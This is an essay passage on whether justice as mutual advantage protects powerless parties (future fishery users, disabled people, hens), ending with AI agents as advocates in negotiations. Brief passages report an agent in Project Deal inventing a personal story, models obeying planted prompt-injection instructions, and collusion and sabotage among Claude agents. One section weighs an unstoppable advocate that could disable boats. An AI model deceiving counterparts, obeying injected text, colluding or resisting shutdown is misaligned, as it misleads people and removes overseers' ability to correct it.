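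### Creatures whose resentment nobody fears

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He accepted that people would owe these creatures no justice and that the creatures could own nothing, though the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat them gently. The example made him uneasy. Sugden (2019) recounts in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that Hume said Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to see the native peoples as such creatures, and had often abandoned humanity as well as justice.

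The best-known modern version of the theory is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier argued that rational people would accept moral limits on their actions if others did too, because everyone gains from the resulting cooperation. His rule for dividing the gains gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when there are two parties. He also restricted what people may bring to the bargain, so that nobody can profit from having first made the others worse off. The present users of the fishery would therefore gain nothing by threatening to blast its reef.

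Gauthier still excluded most parties without power. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, cites the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's explanation that today's able-bodied adults do not need these parties' agreement to get whatever benefits they can offer. The explanation also applies to the hen, because the farmer can take its eggs without its agreement. Gauthier knew that many readers would object, and told them to trust the theory over their intuitions.

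Critics trusted their intuitions about justice over the theory that justice is a contract for mutual benefit. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister, 2010) traces their objection through the work of Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum. Barry pointed out that when power is very unequal, the strong can dominate the weak instead of cooperating with them. Rules that seem deeply unjust can then satisfy a theory that requires rules to leave everyone better off than they would be without them. Allan Gibbard suggested a milder theory, in which people treat others well out of principle, but only those who treat them well in return. Barry replied that this still excludes people who can't provide benefits for others. Buchanan and Nussbaum also concluded that disabled people would be left with charity instead of justice.

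The theory of justice as mutual advantage has some intuitive support. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual advantage"), describes five people who grow tomatoes together. A stranger who did none of the work can ask for some tomatoes, but can hardly complain of injustice if the growers refuse. Eriksson thinks this judgement is strongest if the stranger chose not to help, much weaker if the stranger wanted to help but couldn't, and weakest if the stranger has no other way to survive.

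### A game in which everyone is sometimes helpless

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replied that the critics had assumed a *contribution requirement*, a rule that only those who add to the surplus may share in it. He argued that the theory does not need this requirement and supported the claim with his Provider-Recipient game. In *Sharing with the vulnerable*, Eriksson (2022) explains the version of the game in Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

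Members of a community meet in pairs, with new partners each round and no fixed last round. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, as in the ultimatum game, while an inactive recipient can do nothing, as in the dictator game. Roles are assigned at random, so most people will be in each of them at some time.

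A rule about guilt protects inactive recipients. Everyone starts innocent. A provider must offer half of the good to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one, and anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one, even a generous one. An inactive recipient cannot punish a provider who gives them nothing, but other people will in later rounds.

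A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose that 100 people form 50 pairs in each round. Of the 50 recipients, 20 are active, 20 are temporarily inactive and 10 are permanently inactive. The 90 people who are not permanently inactive take turns in the remaining roles. A share *x* of the good gives its owner a satisfaction of √*x*, so half the good is worth about 71% as much as all of it.

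| Providers share equally with | Average satisfaction of the 90 | Satisfaction of the permanently inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Active recipients only | 0.65 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

The 90 do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with active recipients, because they will sometimes be inactive themselves. The rule works like sickness insurance. This depends on satisfaction growing with the square root of the share, so that a person who has nothing gains more from half the good than a person who has all of it loses by giving half away. If satisfaction were proportional to the share, the 90 would gain nothing by insuring one another.

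Sharing is also stable if people care enough about later rounds. A provider who refuses a helpless partner gains 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 at once. From then on, the provider gets nothing as a recipient, and keeps the good as a provider only when the partner is inactive, which makes an average of 0.33 per round instead of 0.71. With a discount factor of *δ*, the refusal does not pay as long as

0.29 ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × (0.71 − 0.33),

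which holds when *δ* is at least about 0.44. One part of the punishment is doubtful, since an active recipient who turns down a generous offer loses by it. But even if active recipients accepted any offer from guilty providers, however small, sharing would still be stable for *δ* above about 0.66.

Vanderschraaf also considered people with less reason to share, such as someone who meets only inactive recipients when providing. Eriksson reports that this person still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone if they are inactive themselves more than 29.29% of the time. The same figure follows from treating satisfaction as the square root of a person's share. If this person is inactive for a fraction *m* of rounds and provides in the rest, sharing gives a satisfaction of √½ in every round, while keeping everything gives an average of 1 − *m*. Sharing is better when *m* exceeds 1 − √½, or 0.2929.

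### People who will never provide

Vanderschraaf argued that the game shows a system of mutual advantage can include people who are vulnerable all their lives. Eriksson accepts that it explains why self-interested people would help those who are temporarily ill, and children who will work later. She denies that it gives them a reason to help people who will never contribute. The 90 who can contribute do best under the last rule in the table, which insures them against bad luck and excludes the ten who can never give anything back. That rule is also stable when *δ* is above about 0.42.

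Stability alone therefore does not favour including the ten. Eriksson says almost any behaviour can be stable among self-interested people with the right punishments. A community could treat those who help the permanently inactive as guilty. She asks why self-interested people would set up and maintain a punishment system that leaves them worse off than the alternative, and finds no answer in the theory.

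The fishery has the same problem. Scaled to a single boat owner, its figures are 110 for overfishing and 90 for conserving. If the owners also rescue one another at sea, which is worth 50 to each, they can enforce conservation by refusing to rescue anyone who overfishes. An owner who overfishes then gains 20 but loses 50, so conservation is stable, and future users benefit although they can do nothing for the owners. But each owner gets 140 under this arrangement, and would get 160 if they all overfished and still rescued one another. Owners who cared only about themselves would therefore agree to stop making rescue conditional on conservation.

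Sharing with everyone would be easier to defend if nobody could tell who would never recover. The 90 would then have to choose between the first two rules in the table. If permanently inactive people replaced active recipients, sharing with everyone would remain the better choice until more than 28 of the 100 were permanently inactive. Exclusion might also cost more than it saved. Eriksson considers both possibilities but thinks neither helps much, because severe disabilities are often easy to identify and many welfare programmes already single out the people who have them. Hens and people not yet born are even easier to identify.

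Other philosophers have tried to show that everyone contributes something. Disability depends partly on how a society is organised, for example, so ramps or different jobs would let more people work. But in a theory of mutual advantage, others would pay for these changes only if they got more back than they spent. Some writers count trust or affection as a contribution, but Eriksson objects that people's survival should not depend on making someone feel loved. Obeying the law could also count, but self-interested people would reward obedience only from those who could do real damage by disobeying, so the least dangerous people would get the least.

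Sugden agrees that the relationship between contributors and those who can never contribute is not mutually advantageous, but is less troubled by this. His model, the Mutual Aid Game, describes workers who collected money for sick colleagues before there was a welfare state. In each period a randomly chosen worker falls ill, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who refuses to help someone in good standing loses good standing, and gets no help when ill until they have contributed again. If some workers can never contribute, the group can treat them as always in good standing. Helping them is then a stable practice, as long as there are not too many of them and the game is likely to continue.

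Sugden suggests that workers could begin helping each other out of self-interest and later extend the practice to others out of humanity. Once the practice exists, people have a selfish reason to follow it and also come to feel that they ought to. He sees no need to call this justice, and argues that Hume's duties of humanity could be as strict as duties of justice. For example, a father has to care for his children, and parishes in Hume's Britain had a legal duty to support the destitute. Eriksson replies that the label matters, because someone who must appeal to goodwill is in a much weaker position than someone with a claim of justice. Farmed animals may illustrate her point, since few people openly favour cruelty to them, yet most of these animals live in conditions that suit their owners.

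### Possible, guaranteed or likely

Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics often conflate. The first is that justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game answers this, because a single example refutes a claim of impossibility. The second is that the theory does not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this and says the theory's defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. The third is that protection is unlikely. He leaves this to further research on what makes people more or less willing to include the vulnerable.

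The concession about guarantees is a large one, because anyone who thinks justice requires the same basic concern for every person, wherever justice applies, will not be satisfied with a game in which showing such concern is only sometimes advantageous. The game gives some reason to think that people who are ill for a while are likely to be protected, but very little reason to think so for those who can never contribute, since the contributors have a stable alternative that they prefer.

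Van Schoelandt mentions in a note, but sets aside, the complaint that the theory might protect vulnerable people for the wrong reason. The boat owners who conserve in order to be rescued owe conservation to one another. If they all agreed to stop, they would wrong nobody under the theory, even though future users would lose everything. In practice, an advocate for those users would have no standing to object.

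### A chain of generations

Despite the remark about the unborn, Gauthier included at least some later generations in the contract. He observed that people cooperate with others who are older and younger than themselves, and that those younger people will in turn cooperate with people younger still. He argued that this links the living indirectly to the distant future, so each generation has reason to agree to terms that the next can also accept.

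The overlap between generations gives the young some bargaining power. Suppose that the present users of the fishery will need care in old age, worth 30 to them, and that the young will provide it only if they inherit a healthy stock. The present users give up 20 by conserving the stock, so they will conserve it. People born two centuries from now cannot offer the present users anything in exchange for conservation.

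Stephen Gardiner criticised the idea of such a chain in *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009). His work on climate change focuses on actions with immediate benefits and much later costs, which tempt each generation to pass the problem on. Suppose that parents overfish, but the damage appears only in their grandchildren's time. The children then have no self-interested reason to withhold care from their parents, and may even enjoy cheaper fish. The grandchildren could in theory refuse to care for the children as a penalty for failing to punish the parents. If the children expected this, they might demand conservation.

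But this chain works only if every generation punishes people for failing to punish others. Parents and children would both be better off if they ignored the damage, much as the contributors in Vanderschraaf's game would be better off excluding people who never provide. Protection for distant generations is therefore possible, but the chain doesn't make it likely.

Self-interest might matter less if some living people cared about later generations. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, shows that such concern can backfire when people act separately. In Greta's Dilemma, his game named after the climate activist Greta Thunberg, Johnny Won chooses between farming and making bricks, and Jaya Tu chooses between coal mining and dairy farming. Their choices affect a poor future generation.

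| Won and Tu choose | Won earns | Tu earns | Future generation gets | Won's earnings plus the future's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, coal | 100 | 101 | 2 | 102 |
| Farming, dairy | 100 | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| Bricks, coal | 101 | 100 | 0 | 101 |
| Bricks, dairy | 101 | 101 | 4 | 105 |

If both care only about money, Won makes bricks whatever Tu does, Tu's best response is dairy, and the future generation gets 4. If Won starts to value the future generation's payoff as much as his own, farming becomes better for him whatever Tu does. But once Won farms, coal earns Tu more than dairy, so Tu switches to coal and the future generation's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

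A binding contract in which Won pays Tu 2 to choose dairy would solve the problem. Tu would have 102 instead of 101, and Won would have 98 and the satisfaction of seeing the future generation get 8. Both would prefer this to having no contract. A contract for mutual benefit can therefore protect a party that contributes nothing, if someone who does contribute wants that party protected and can pay for it. The protection lasts only as long as the contributor's concern for that party. Eriksson makes a similar point about disabled children, whose parents' love may secure them a share until the parents die.

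### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Rawls rejected principles that reward threat advantage. He kept the idea of an agreement, but his parties choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their own talents, wealth and social position from them. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, explains why this removes bargaining power. In an ordinary bargain, very talented people might refuse terms that stop them from exploiting others. Behind the veil, they don't know that they are talented, so they can't use their talent to bargain for better terms.

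The parties in Rawls's theory still look after their own interests, but their self-interest is only a device. Lister cites Samuel Freeman's reply to Nussbaum that the motives of these imaginary parties are not those of the citizens who use them to think about justice. Rawls also measured mutual advantage against equality rather than the disagreement point, as Otsuka (2025) notes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*.

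Changing the benchmark alone reverses the result in the fishery. Starting from (110, 0), conservation leaves the present users 20 worse off, so it is not to their advantage. With an equal division as the benchmark, the present users would overfish but set aside half of the 110 for the future users, leaving each side with 55. If they conserved and the two sides shared the 120 equally, each would have 60. Conservation is now mutually advantageous, although the boats and the fish are the same, because the present users no longer have a prior claim to the 110.

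The veil gives a similar result without any sharing of income, provided that people behind it don't know whether they are present or future users. Overfishing gives a present user 110 and a future user 0, while conservation gives them 90 and 30. A person who looks only at the worst case will choose conservation, however small the chance of being a future user. A person who maximises the average will choose it if that chance is above 40%. But if everyone behind the veil knows that they are a present user, they will compare 110 with 90 and choose to overfish, even if they don't know their own wealth or skill.

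Rawls's veil of ignorance protects future people only if they are represented behind it. Rawls assumed that the parties all belong to one generation, though they don't know which, rather than including people from every generation. This assumption alone gives them no reason to save, because earlier generations have either saved already or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Rawls at first added the assumption that people care about their descendants. Later he required the parties to choose a rule for saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This is a reasonable test of fairness between generations, but Rawls had to add it because self-interest behind the veil would not have produced it.

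Rawls's theory assumes that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life, and leaves permanent, severe disabilities for later. Stark argues that this does not deny anyone justice. On her reading, being a person is enough for a claim to justice, and the assumption means only that the principles for sharing the products of cooperation apply just to people who take part in it. Jonathan Quong would provide for severely disabled people through a separate duty to help those in distress. Lister doubts such solutions because they seem to come from the conviction that disabled people have claims, rather than from the theory itself.

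Lister's own proposal keeps reciprocity but separates people who are unwilling to contribute from those who are unable. He argues that fair shares matter because they express respect between equals, and that people show a lack of respect when they refuse to contribute, but not when they are unable to. Justice therefore depends on others being ready to do their part if they can. This includes disabled people without having to find something useful for them to do, and it could plausibly include future people, who are no less willing than anyone else to respect others. It fits hens badly, since they cannot take part in a relationship of mutual respect. They would have to rely on duties to prevent suffering, which Lister thinks people owe even if they can expect nothing in return.

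Contract theorists disagree most plainly about whom to represent when they discuss animals. Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue* (1992), argued that moral rules are those rational agents would agree on for dealing with one another. Animals are not rational agents, so nobody represents them when the agents choose the rules, and cruelty to animals is wrong mainly for what it reveals about a person's character. Carruthers included babies and people with severe mental disabilities among those protected because there is no sharp line between them and other humans, and a society that tried to draw one would be dangerous and unstable. Their protection therefore depends on the line being hard to draw, and Eriksson's point that people can easily identify severe disabilities casts doubt on that.

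Mark Rowlands replied in *Contractarianism and Animal Rights* (1997) that the veil of ignorance should also hide whether someone is rational or human. The veil hides wealth and talent because nobody deserves to be born with them, and nobody deserves to be born rational or human either. People who might turn out to be hens would be unlikely to agree to battery cages. The parties must be able to reason while they choose, but they need not know that they will be able to reason afterwards, just as a rich person can choose principles without knowing that they are rich.

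Carruthers had already rejected an earlier form of this proposal. He thought that if morality is a set of rules that rational agents make for themselves, nothing in the theory justifies asking them to imagine being something else, and anyone who adds that step has already decided that animals count. Adding it is a moral decision, as he says, but so is limiting the contract to rational agents. Rowlands at least gives a reason for his decision, which Rawls had already accepted for wealth and talent.

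Without using a veil of ignorance, Vanderschraaf argued in 2011 that if people need not contribute in order to benefit, a system of mutual advantage might have to cover embryos and certain nonhuman creatures as well. He concluded that the theory's real problem might be that it includes too many. In practice, a theory that permits almost any membership gives a hen little security, because the existing members still decide whom to include.

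With or without a veil of ignorance, someone has to decide who is represented before the parties can agree on what each gets. The same would be true if an AI model simulated an ideal agreement. Rawls and Rowlands argue for including people regardless of their power, and they may well be right. But their arguments appeal to fairness, and boat owners who already know they will die before the fish run out can fully understand those arguments and still prefer 110 to 90.

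## What an AI advocate can gain with a seat but no leverage

Boat owners who prefer 110 to 90 might still let an AI advocate for the future users join their talks. It would have no veto and nothing to threaten them with. What it could achieve there depends partly on how well it negotiates, and recent trials in which AI agents bargained with each other give some idea of what that skill is worth.

### What a better negotiator wins

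In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

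Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in parallel, purely for research. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price. These figures may be slightly too high because they cover only completed deals, and Opus agents may have picked better opportunities.

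The people with weaker agents did not notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

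One of the items was a broken folding bike. An Opus agent sold it for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Both sides' agents accepted both prices, so they would presumably have accepted anything in between, and skill determined where the price fell. If *s* is the least the seller will take and *b* is the most the buyer will pay, the price is

*s* + *k*(*b* − *s*),

where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the seller's skill relative to the buyer's. If the buyer will pay at most $30 and the seller wants at least $38, no value of *k* gives a price that both will accept.

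The fishery without a fund is a case of this kind. The future users cannot pay anything, so even a skilled negotiator has no price to negotiate. With a fund, the price can be anywhere from 20 to 30, and a perfect negotiator would get the future users 10 instead of the 5 they get from an equal split.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, probably because the stronger agents found more of the people who already stood to gain from a trade, rather than because their skill created agreements. Finding such people is useful, but it depends on their existing.

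The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents knew the people they traded for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check their agents' guesses. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their owners. When Anthropic reran the trading with different models and instructions, the model again mattered more than the instructions.

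A hen cannot answer questions, so its advocate has to rely on research into how hens behave when they have a choice.

### A weakness that everyone knows about

Negotiators usually hide how badly they need a deal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured what this secrecy is worth with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a scripted opponent reacts to what an agent says and does. A careful agent that followed simple rules and never revealed its client's limit won, on average, 70% of what it could have won above that limit. When Liu added one sentence that gave the limit away, the agent won nothing, because the opponent offered exactly that amount and held to it. If an agent admits that its client has no alternative, the opponent gives up at most half of what is available. (Liu made this opponent deliberately ruthless. AI negotiators often fail to exploit what they learn.)

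Everyone knows that hens and future people have no alternative, but their advocate can still hide how much it is able to pay. If the present users find out that conservation is worth 30 to the fund, they can hold out for a payment of nearly 30.

Besides keeping secrets, the careful agent got the opponent to raise its best offer by producing evidence that counted under the opponent's own policy, such as a receipt from within the return period. The offer rose again when the agent took the complaint to a higher level. The careful agent got the right outcome without betraying its client 92% of the time, compared with 13% and 15% for two simpler agents that never used evidence or complained. But a receipt works because the shop has already promised to honour it, and the boat owners have made no such promise about the fish.

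Language models did worse than the careful agent. Success rates among the 17 that Liu tested ranged from 6% to 75%, and nearly half of all their agreements breached some duty to the client. An advocate that performs this badly might waste even the small gains available.

### Finding the missing 8

An advocate without leverage can still try to change what the others want, what they know, or what a concession costs them. Suppose the present users value each unit that goes to future users at *w* units of their own. They will conserve if

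30*w* + *m* > 20,

where *m* is anything else they gain by conserving. If *w* is 0.4, conservation is worth 12 to them and costs them 20, so the advocate has to find just over 8 more.

Information helps if they have their facts wrong. For example, they would conserve if they learned that conservation brings future users more than 50. News about their own income would be more powerful. If they learned that overfishing would damage the stock so quickly that they would earn only 95 from it, they would see that conservation costs them 5 and choose it. If they would earn less than 90 from overfishing, they would conserve even if they cared about nobody else.

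They also have to believe the advocate. While arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, one agent in Project Deal made up a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a human online. An advocate that nobody needs or fears has little to bargain with except its credibility, so an invented fact about fish stocks would be much more damaging.

The present users may accept a modest proposal even when they would reject full conservation. Suppose closing the spawning ground for a few weeks would make the present users lose 4 and the future users gain 12. The present users value that 12 at 4.8, so they accept. An AI agent can compare thousands of variations on a fishing plan, which may be its greatest practical advantage over a human spokesman. But the future users get only 12 instead of 30, and if the present users didn't care about future users at all, they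 would accept only changes that left them no worse off.

Allies can pay the difference. A hotel that depends on divers might pay the present users 10 to conserve. But the hotel would be paying for what it wants, and might be satisfied with a plan that protects the coral and does little for the fish.

Publicity can make overfishing less profitable. If customers avoided boats that overfish, and this cut the earnings from overfishing from 110 to 100, conservation would cost only 10 and the present users would choose it. This leverage belongs to the customers, though, and lasts only while they stay attentive. The advocate can use it by withholding approval. If shoppers trust the advocate, a retailer that wants a welfare label has something to lose when the advocate refuses to sign. The advocate has a reason to refuse if the cages are bad, because approving them once would make its approval worth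 less the next time.

### A loan that later generations repay

Future users could also pay for conservation themselves if someone advanced them the money. The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley proposed something like this for climate change. A World Climate Bank would borrow to pay for climate protection, and the later generations who benefit would repay the debt, so people alive today would not have to make a sacrifice.

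In the fishery, a lender could pay the present users 25 to conserve, and the future users would inherit fish worth 30 and a debt of 25. The payoffs are (115, 5), the same as with a fund, but nobody has to donate the money.

Interest limits how long such a loan can last. The present users need at least 20, and conservation is worth 30 to the people who repay, so interest can add at most 10 to the debt. At 2% a year, a debt of 20 grows to 30 in about 20 years. A longer loan works only if conservation keeps producing benefits, so that each generation can pay the interest and pass the debt on.

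If the present users leave fish in the sea and consume something else instead, that has to come from the present economy, because the loan does not bring goods back from the future. Lenders can consume less now and later sell the debt to younger people. Or the whole society can invest less in things such as roads and harbours, so that future people inherit more fish but less infrastructure.

Nobody can ask the future users whether they want the loan. Present users could borrow the 25 in future users' name, spend it and overfish anyway. One safeguard would be to repay lenders only from the fishery's future income. The lenders would then be powerful living people with a reason to insist on conservation, because they would lose their money if the stock collapsed. Future users might still refuse to repay a debt they never agreed to, and lenders who feared this would charge more interest.

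One could also object that the scheme is unfair, since the people who would suffer the damage are paying others not to cause it. The future users are still better off with 5 than with nothing. Hens would not benefit from such a scheme, because they never own anything they could use to repay a loan.

### Students who spoke for later groups

The closest test with people took place in 2014 at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Researchers arranged 180 students in 12 chains, each with five groups of three. The groups in a chain took turns, and each had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. For the first group, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Every time a group chose A, both options paid 900 yen less for the groups after it. Later groups could do nothing to earlier ones in return.

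In seven of the chains, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This spokesman received a share of the group's money like everyone else, and option B gave the group less to share. Groups with a spokesman chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one.

The spokesmen achieved this by persuasion. A stubborn member in either kind of group could have put pressure on the others, because a group that missed the deadline earned nothing, but groups with a spokesman took just under six minutes on average, well within the limit. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the spokesmen's partners said they favoured B, compared with 28% of students in ordinary groups and about 70% of the spokesmen themselves. The spokesmen mattered most in groups where at least one member was not already inclined to be generous. When all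 three members were, about half the groups chose B with or without a spokesman.

An advocate could probably achieve less elsewhere than this result suggests. The 60 decisions came from only 12 chains, and they were not independent because each group could see what its predecessors had chosen. The researchers suspected that Japanese students might feel obliged to play a role that professors had given them. Participants could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, but people today cannot meet those who will live in 2150. Each spokesman was one of three people in the group, while an advocate might face hundreds of boat owners.

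An AI advocate may also be less convincing than the students, who gave up their own money when they argued for option B. An AI agent loses nothing by asking other people to make sacrifices. Even when the spokesman shared the cost, 40% of the groups chose A.

The researchers later worked with Japanese districts, where some residents take the role of a future generation and draw up a plan with residents who speak for the present.

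### AI agents that play a part

Replacing the students with AI agents would make such experiments much cheaper, but AI agents may respond to their assigned roles rather than to one another. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) put an environmental activist in a game with an industrialist, a government and a citizen, all played by language models. Each made a single choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, without seeing the others' choices.

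In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution. In these scenarios, agents given descriptions of their characters' motives almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they also had a complete table of payoffs. When the researchers removed the descriptions but kept the table, the two Qwen models settled on pollution 65% to 90% of the time. The other two models did not settle on it in either condition.

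An industrialist agent that decides to produce cleanly may therefore just be acting out what its model associates with the role. The activist didn't persuade it, since the agents never spoke to each other. Manoranjan and Gaikwad did not vary the activist's leverage, so their experiment doesn't measure how much an advocate loses by having none. All the models were small, and stronger ones might follow the payoffs more closely.

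Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, varied how much one agent needed the other, though their agents played for themselves rather than on someone else's behalf. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares, and each move uses up one chip of the matching colour. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and nothing if it doesn't get there. On some boards, neither agent can finish without the other's chips. On others, Red can finish alone, but Blue needs Red's help.

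Suppose Red and Blue each start with 16 chips and need six moves, but Blue is one red chip short. Without a trade, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets 0. If Blue gets the red chip in exchange for two blue ones, Red gets 75 and Blue gets 65. Red doesn't need Blue, but Blue has something to offer in return, as the future users do when they have a fund.

Even so, Wyse and colleagues found that language models did poorly on these lopsided boards. The agents got better results from contracts that they negotiated themselves and the game enforced than from ordinary trading. In one kind of contract, an agent could promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it finished, so Blue could give Red some of the points it earned with Red's help. The climate loan works similarly. A dependent party may therefore gain more from being able to make a binding promise than from a more eloquent agent, as long as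 it will have something to give later.

### Simulating a fair agreement instead

The future users might not need an advocate if every AI agent already took their interests into account. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when people's interests conflict, an AI agent should work out what everyone affected would agree to and do that. Simulating a negotiation takes a lot of computing, so the agent would do it only when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. Otherwise it would use shortcuts, such as following a familiar rule.

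One proposal is to judge an arrangement by the product of everyone's gains over "a non-cooperative baseline". This is Nash's formula, and the baseline is its disagreement point. The agent then picks the method of reasoning with the best expected result after deducting for the resources it uses.

In one set of test stories by Levine and colleagues, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. If the stranger offers more than $1 million for sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn, the neighbour would probably negotiate a share and agree. If the offer is less than $20 for breaking all the windows, the neighbour would refuse. The researchers wrote 240 further cases about AI agents and tested four models on them. Nearly all the models' answers matched the ones the researchers considered correct when the models simulated a negotiation, but when they only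 followed rules, they often missed cases in which breaking a rule would benefit everybody.

The neighbour does well in these stories because property law has already fixed the disagreement point as an undamaged house that the neighbour owns. Nothing similar protects the future users of the fishery. If the disagreement point is what the present users would do on their own, (110, 0), the simulated agreement is to overfish, as it would be in a real negotiation.

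One of the shortcuts gives the opposite answer. When simulating a negotiation would take too many resources, the agent can add up everyone's welfare with weights fixed in advance, and Levine and colleagues think equal weights might be a reasonable default. Equal weights give the utilitarian solution, which favors conservation by 120 to 110.

| How the agent decides | Its choice | Future users get |
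|---|---|---|
| Product of gains, starting from (110, 0) | Overfish | 0 |
| Product of gains, starting from (0, 0) | Conserve | 30 |
| Sum of everyone's payoffs, with equal weights | Conserve | 30 |

The future users would thus get 30 if the agent was short of time and used the shortcut, but nothing if it had enough time to calculate the ideal that the shortcut approximates. Their protection would depend on how much computing the agent could do.

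Levine and colleagues value agreement because it prevents one party from imposing its view on the others, and they exclude agreements based on coercion or deception. But present users can impose overfishing on future users without coercing or deceiving anyone. The paper does not discuss animals or people not yet born, though in its ideal case everyone a decision might affect would take part. It also mentions other versions of contractualism, including one based on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Future users could reasonably reject a rule that leaves them with nothing, but an agent using this version would need a way to decide what is reasonable.

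An agent with a fair baseline would also attract few corporate customers, because it would give away 20 of a company's 110 to strangers while competitors' agents kept everything.

### Giving the advocate a weapon

The advocate would achieve much more with real power. If it could disable the boats' engines, and the owners believed it would, the future users could get the full 30 from conservation, as they do when fishing requires their consent.

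The owners would believe the threat only if they could not switch the advocate off. Living people would then have no way to stop it, and its clients could not tell it to stop either. If it misjudged the fish stock and closed a healthy fishery, nobody could make it reverse the decision.

It would also be hard to say how much force such an agent should use. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so an agent that added up their interests could justify almost any harm to people living now. Other groups would want similar weapons for their own agents, and could also claim to speak for future people.

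Present-day agents are also too easy to hijack. In Liu's test, the models obeyed instructions planted in the opponent's messages in 5% to 57% of the cases that contained them. A hijacked agent that can only talk can at worst make a bad deal or leak a secret, but if it can stop a fishing fleet, anyone who can slip it a message might be able to stop the fleet. Agents can also misbehave without outside interference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

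A court order that keeps the boats in harbour changes the disagreement point just as sabotage would. But a judge can hear the owners first and can lift the order if the advocate turns out to be wrong.

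## Four kinds of rule that can replace leverage

A court order that keeps the boats in harbour is an *imposed rule*, meaning one that binds the negotiators whether or not the protected party could have bargained for it. Lawmakers can write four kinds of imposed rule. The first changes what happens when there is no agreement, and the second forbids outcomes that leave the weak party with too little. The other two take the decision away from the negotiators and have officials either choose the policy that does the most good overall or divide the proceeds according to each side's claims. All four can protect the fishery's future users, but they burden its present users to different degrees, and people can evade them in different ways.

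### Making conservation the default

Any party can cause disagreement by refusing, as Kıbrıs notes. But refusing doesn't help future users while disagreement means overfishing. Suppose the law instead requires present users to conserve unless the future users' advocate agrees to something else. The disagreement point becomes (90, 30), so an advocate whose only power is to refuse secures the full 30 for future users.

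The present users might try to buy permission to overfish. They would pay up to 20, because overfishing would earn them 20 more. The future users would lose 30, so a loyal advocate would not accept less than that. Partial exemptions fail too, because the future users lose 3 for every 2 that the present users gain by fishing harder. Conservation therefore stays in place even if both sides can pay.

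The table compares this default with other legal starting points, using the Nash solution.

| If there is no agreement | Disagreement point | Result if nobody can pay | Result if both can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present users fish freely | (110, 0) | (110, 0) | (115, 5) |
| The fishery closes and nobody gets the fish | (0, 0) | (90, 30) | (60, 60) |
| The fishery closes and future users keep the fish | (0, 30) | (90, 30) | (45, 75) |
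| Present users conserve | (90, 30) | (90, 30) | (90, 30) |

The second row describes a veto backed by closure, and the third describes something close to a property right in the stock. Both give the future users more than conservation alone would, provided the present users can pay for permission to fish. But they are much harder on the present users, who end up with 60 or 45 instead of 110. A conservation default leaves the present users only 20 worse off. Its outcome also depends less on the advocate's skill, since there is nothing left to bargain over. With a veto and payments, an advocate whose bargaining weight was only 10% would get 12 rather than 60.

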